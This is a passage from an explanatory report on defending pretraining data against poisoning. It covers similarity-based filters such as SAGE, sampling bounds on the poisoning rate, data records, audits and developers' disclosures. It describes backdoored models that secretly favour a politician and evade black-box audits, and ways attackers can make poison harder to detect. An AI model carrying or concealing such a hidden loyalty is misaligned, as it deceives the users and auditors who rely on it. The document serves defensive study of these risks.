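The sums run over the 22 verified images, sim is the similarity between two vectors, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

For example, when τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones scores 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is 0.7 instead, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it. The user doesn't have to assume a poisoned fraction, because the number of removals depends on how many images resemble the confirmed poison.

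In every test of three attacks that don't use a trigger, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000, and removed no more than 2% of the data. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

The choice of clean examples had a large effect. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when given two clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the examples without balancing the classes. The equivalent for text would be to verify a few documents from every language and type of source, although Han and colleagues tested only images.

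Finding the first poisoned examples is much harder in a pretraining corpus. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an expert has to check about 200 random samples to find two. If 1,000 of 100 million documents are poisoned, the expert has to check about 200,000. The first examples would probably have to come from an earlier incident or from documents that another filter had flagged. An attacker can also make their documents less alike. Han and colleagues suggest this would make each one less effective but harder to find.

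Confirmed clean examples are easier to obtain, but mistakes can make a filter much less effective. Zeng and colleagues tested an image filter that relies on 100 images assumed to be clean. Replacing one of them with a poisoned image reduced the share of poison the filter caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a random sample of 100 documents has about a 0.1% chance of containing any poison. The risk is much higher if the developer picks the examples from a source that an attacker has targeted.

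Random checks can also put an upper limit on α, if the checkers can recognise poison. Finding no poison in n randomly chosen documents means α is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1,000 of 100 million documents are poisoned, checkers would have to find no poison in about 300,000. If they missed 86% of the poison, roughly as Zeng and colleagues' reviewers did when the poisoned images were correctly labelled, the check would need about 2.1 million documents.

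### Records and audits after training

The record of an assumed β should give a reviewer enough detail to repeat the calculation, not just a value such as 0.01%. It should include the harm, m*, the estimate for each source, the probabilities, the cut-off, the recall for each kind of planted poison, and the share of each source that the filter removed.

The documents need records too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the web address and date of each document, the model that wrote any synthetic text, and every filter or other change applied to the data. If someone later finds poison from a particular website, the developer can look up the other documents from that site and the version of the filter that let them through. These records show where a document came from but not whether it is clean, since an attacker may have taken over a respectable site.

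Forethought's agenda ranks companies' defences by how much they record and control. In Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from secretly replacing it. Plan B omits the data record, and Plan C includes only the audits. The author suspects leading companies are currently at Plan C, and expects even Plan B to be inadequate eventually. The agenda is about future attacks that could give very capable AI systems a hidden loyalty, but the same training data records would help check an assumed poisoning fraction today.

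Audits are a weak substitute, because an audit that finds nothing is little evidence that fewer than m* poisoned documents survived. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to secretly favour one politician, and none of their standard questioning methods detected this unless the auditor knew which politician it was. Banerjee and Aarne think examining a model's internal workings often reveals backdoors that questioning misses, but they warn that attackers could design backdoors to avoid this too.

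Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what a deployed agent does, because no one can guarantee clean data. Monitoring doesn't change the number of poisoned documents, but it can reduce the loss they cause. If it halved the loss in the invented case from 100 to 50, the moderate filter's expected loss would fall to 1.2. The moderate filter would then have a lower expected loss than the strict one unless the probability of 10,000 poisoned documents was above 3.6%.

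### Signs of a wrong number

Results that change sharply with β are one warning, as in the grid procedure. A developer could filter a corpus assuming 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 poisoned documents, train a small model on each version, and compare the models. If the answers on one subject change abruptly between the last two, the cause is probably among the documents that only the stricter filter removed. If those documents are poisoned, 4,000 was too low, and if they are genuine, the stricter filter is removing useful text. Stable results are less informative, because ordinary tests don't contain an attacker's secret trigger.

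A disproportionate share of removals from one language or source is also a warning sign. For example, if a filter removes 0.5% of a corpus and a source with 2% of the documents accounts for 30% of the removals, the filter is removing 7.5% of that source's documents. The source may be under attack, or the filter may be flagging an unfamiliar style. Reading a random sample of the removed documents will often show which, unless the poison looks like ordinary text. If most of the documents are genuine, a separate cut-off for that source would limit the damage, but the developer would have to measure recall there again.

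Poisoned documents found after filtering give the most direct evidence about whether the assumed number was right. Suppose a developer assumed 1,000 poisoned documents and measured 99% recall, so about 10 should have survived the filter. If an investigation finds 40, either the corpus contained about 4,000 before filtering, or recall against this attack was only 96%, or both estimates were somewhat wrong. The investigation may also have missed some, so 40 is a minimum.

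### What developers and standards bodies disclose

No AI developer or standards body appears to have published the amount of poison it assumes in pretraining data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes filtering for quality, safety and illegal content, but doesn't mention poisoning. The summary follows a form for the EU's AI Act. The form has sections on copyright and illegal content but none on poisoning. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional space for other information about data processing.

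Anthropic gives more detail, but no number. In its risk report, the company says it runs a limited set of automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data and regularly checks samples by hand. It expects to catch attempts to insert large amounts of suspicious data, but says this isn't enough to rule out the risk. It doesn't define "large", and 250 documents would be a tiny amount in a modern corpus. It has withheld some details of the filtering to protect its intellectual property.

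Anthropic has also publicised m*, the number of poisoned documents that can cause harm. Its announcement of the 250-document study calls percentages unrealistic because, in a large corpus, they imply more poison than would probably ever exist. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, warns in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Both statements are about m*, but a developer also needs an estimate of m to choose a filter.

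Banerjee and Aarne write that no framework defines levels of security against tampering with AI systems, and they ask the US standards agency, NIST, to create voluntary ones. They also want the government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. These exercises could improve estimates of m and recall.

Developers have some reason to keep the assumed number and the filter's recall secret, since an attacker who knew both could work out how many documents to plant. Forethought recommends restricting access to details of the filters, as do Banerjee and Aarne. But a developer could show the figures to an outside auditor in confidence, or publish the method used to choose them.
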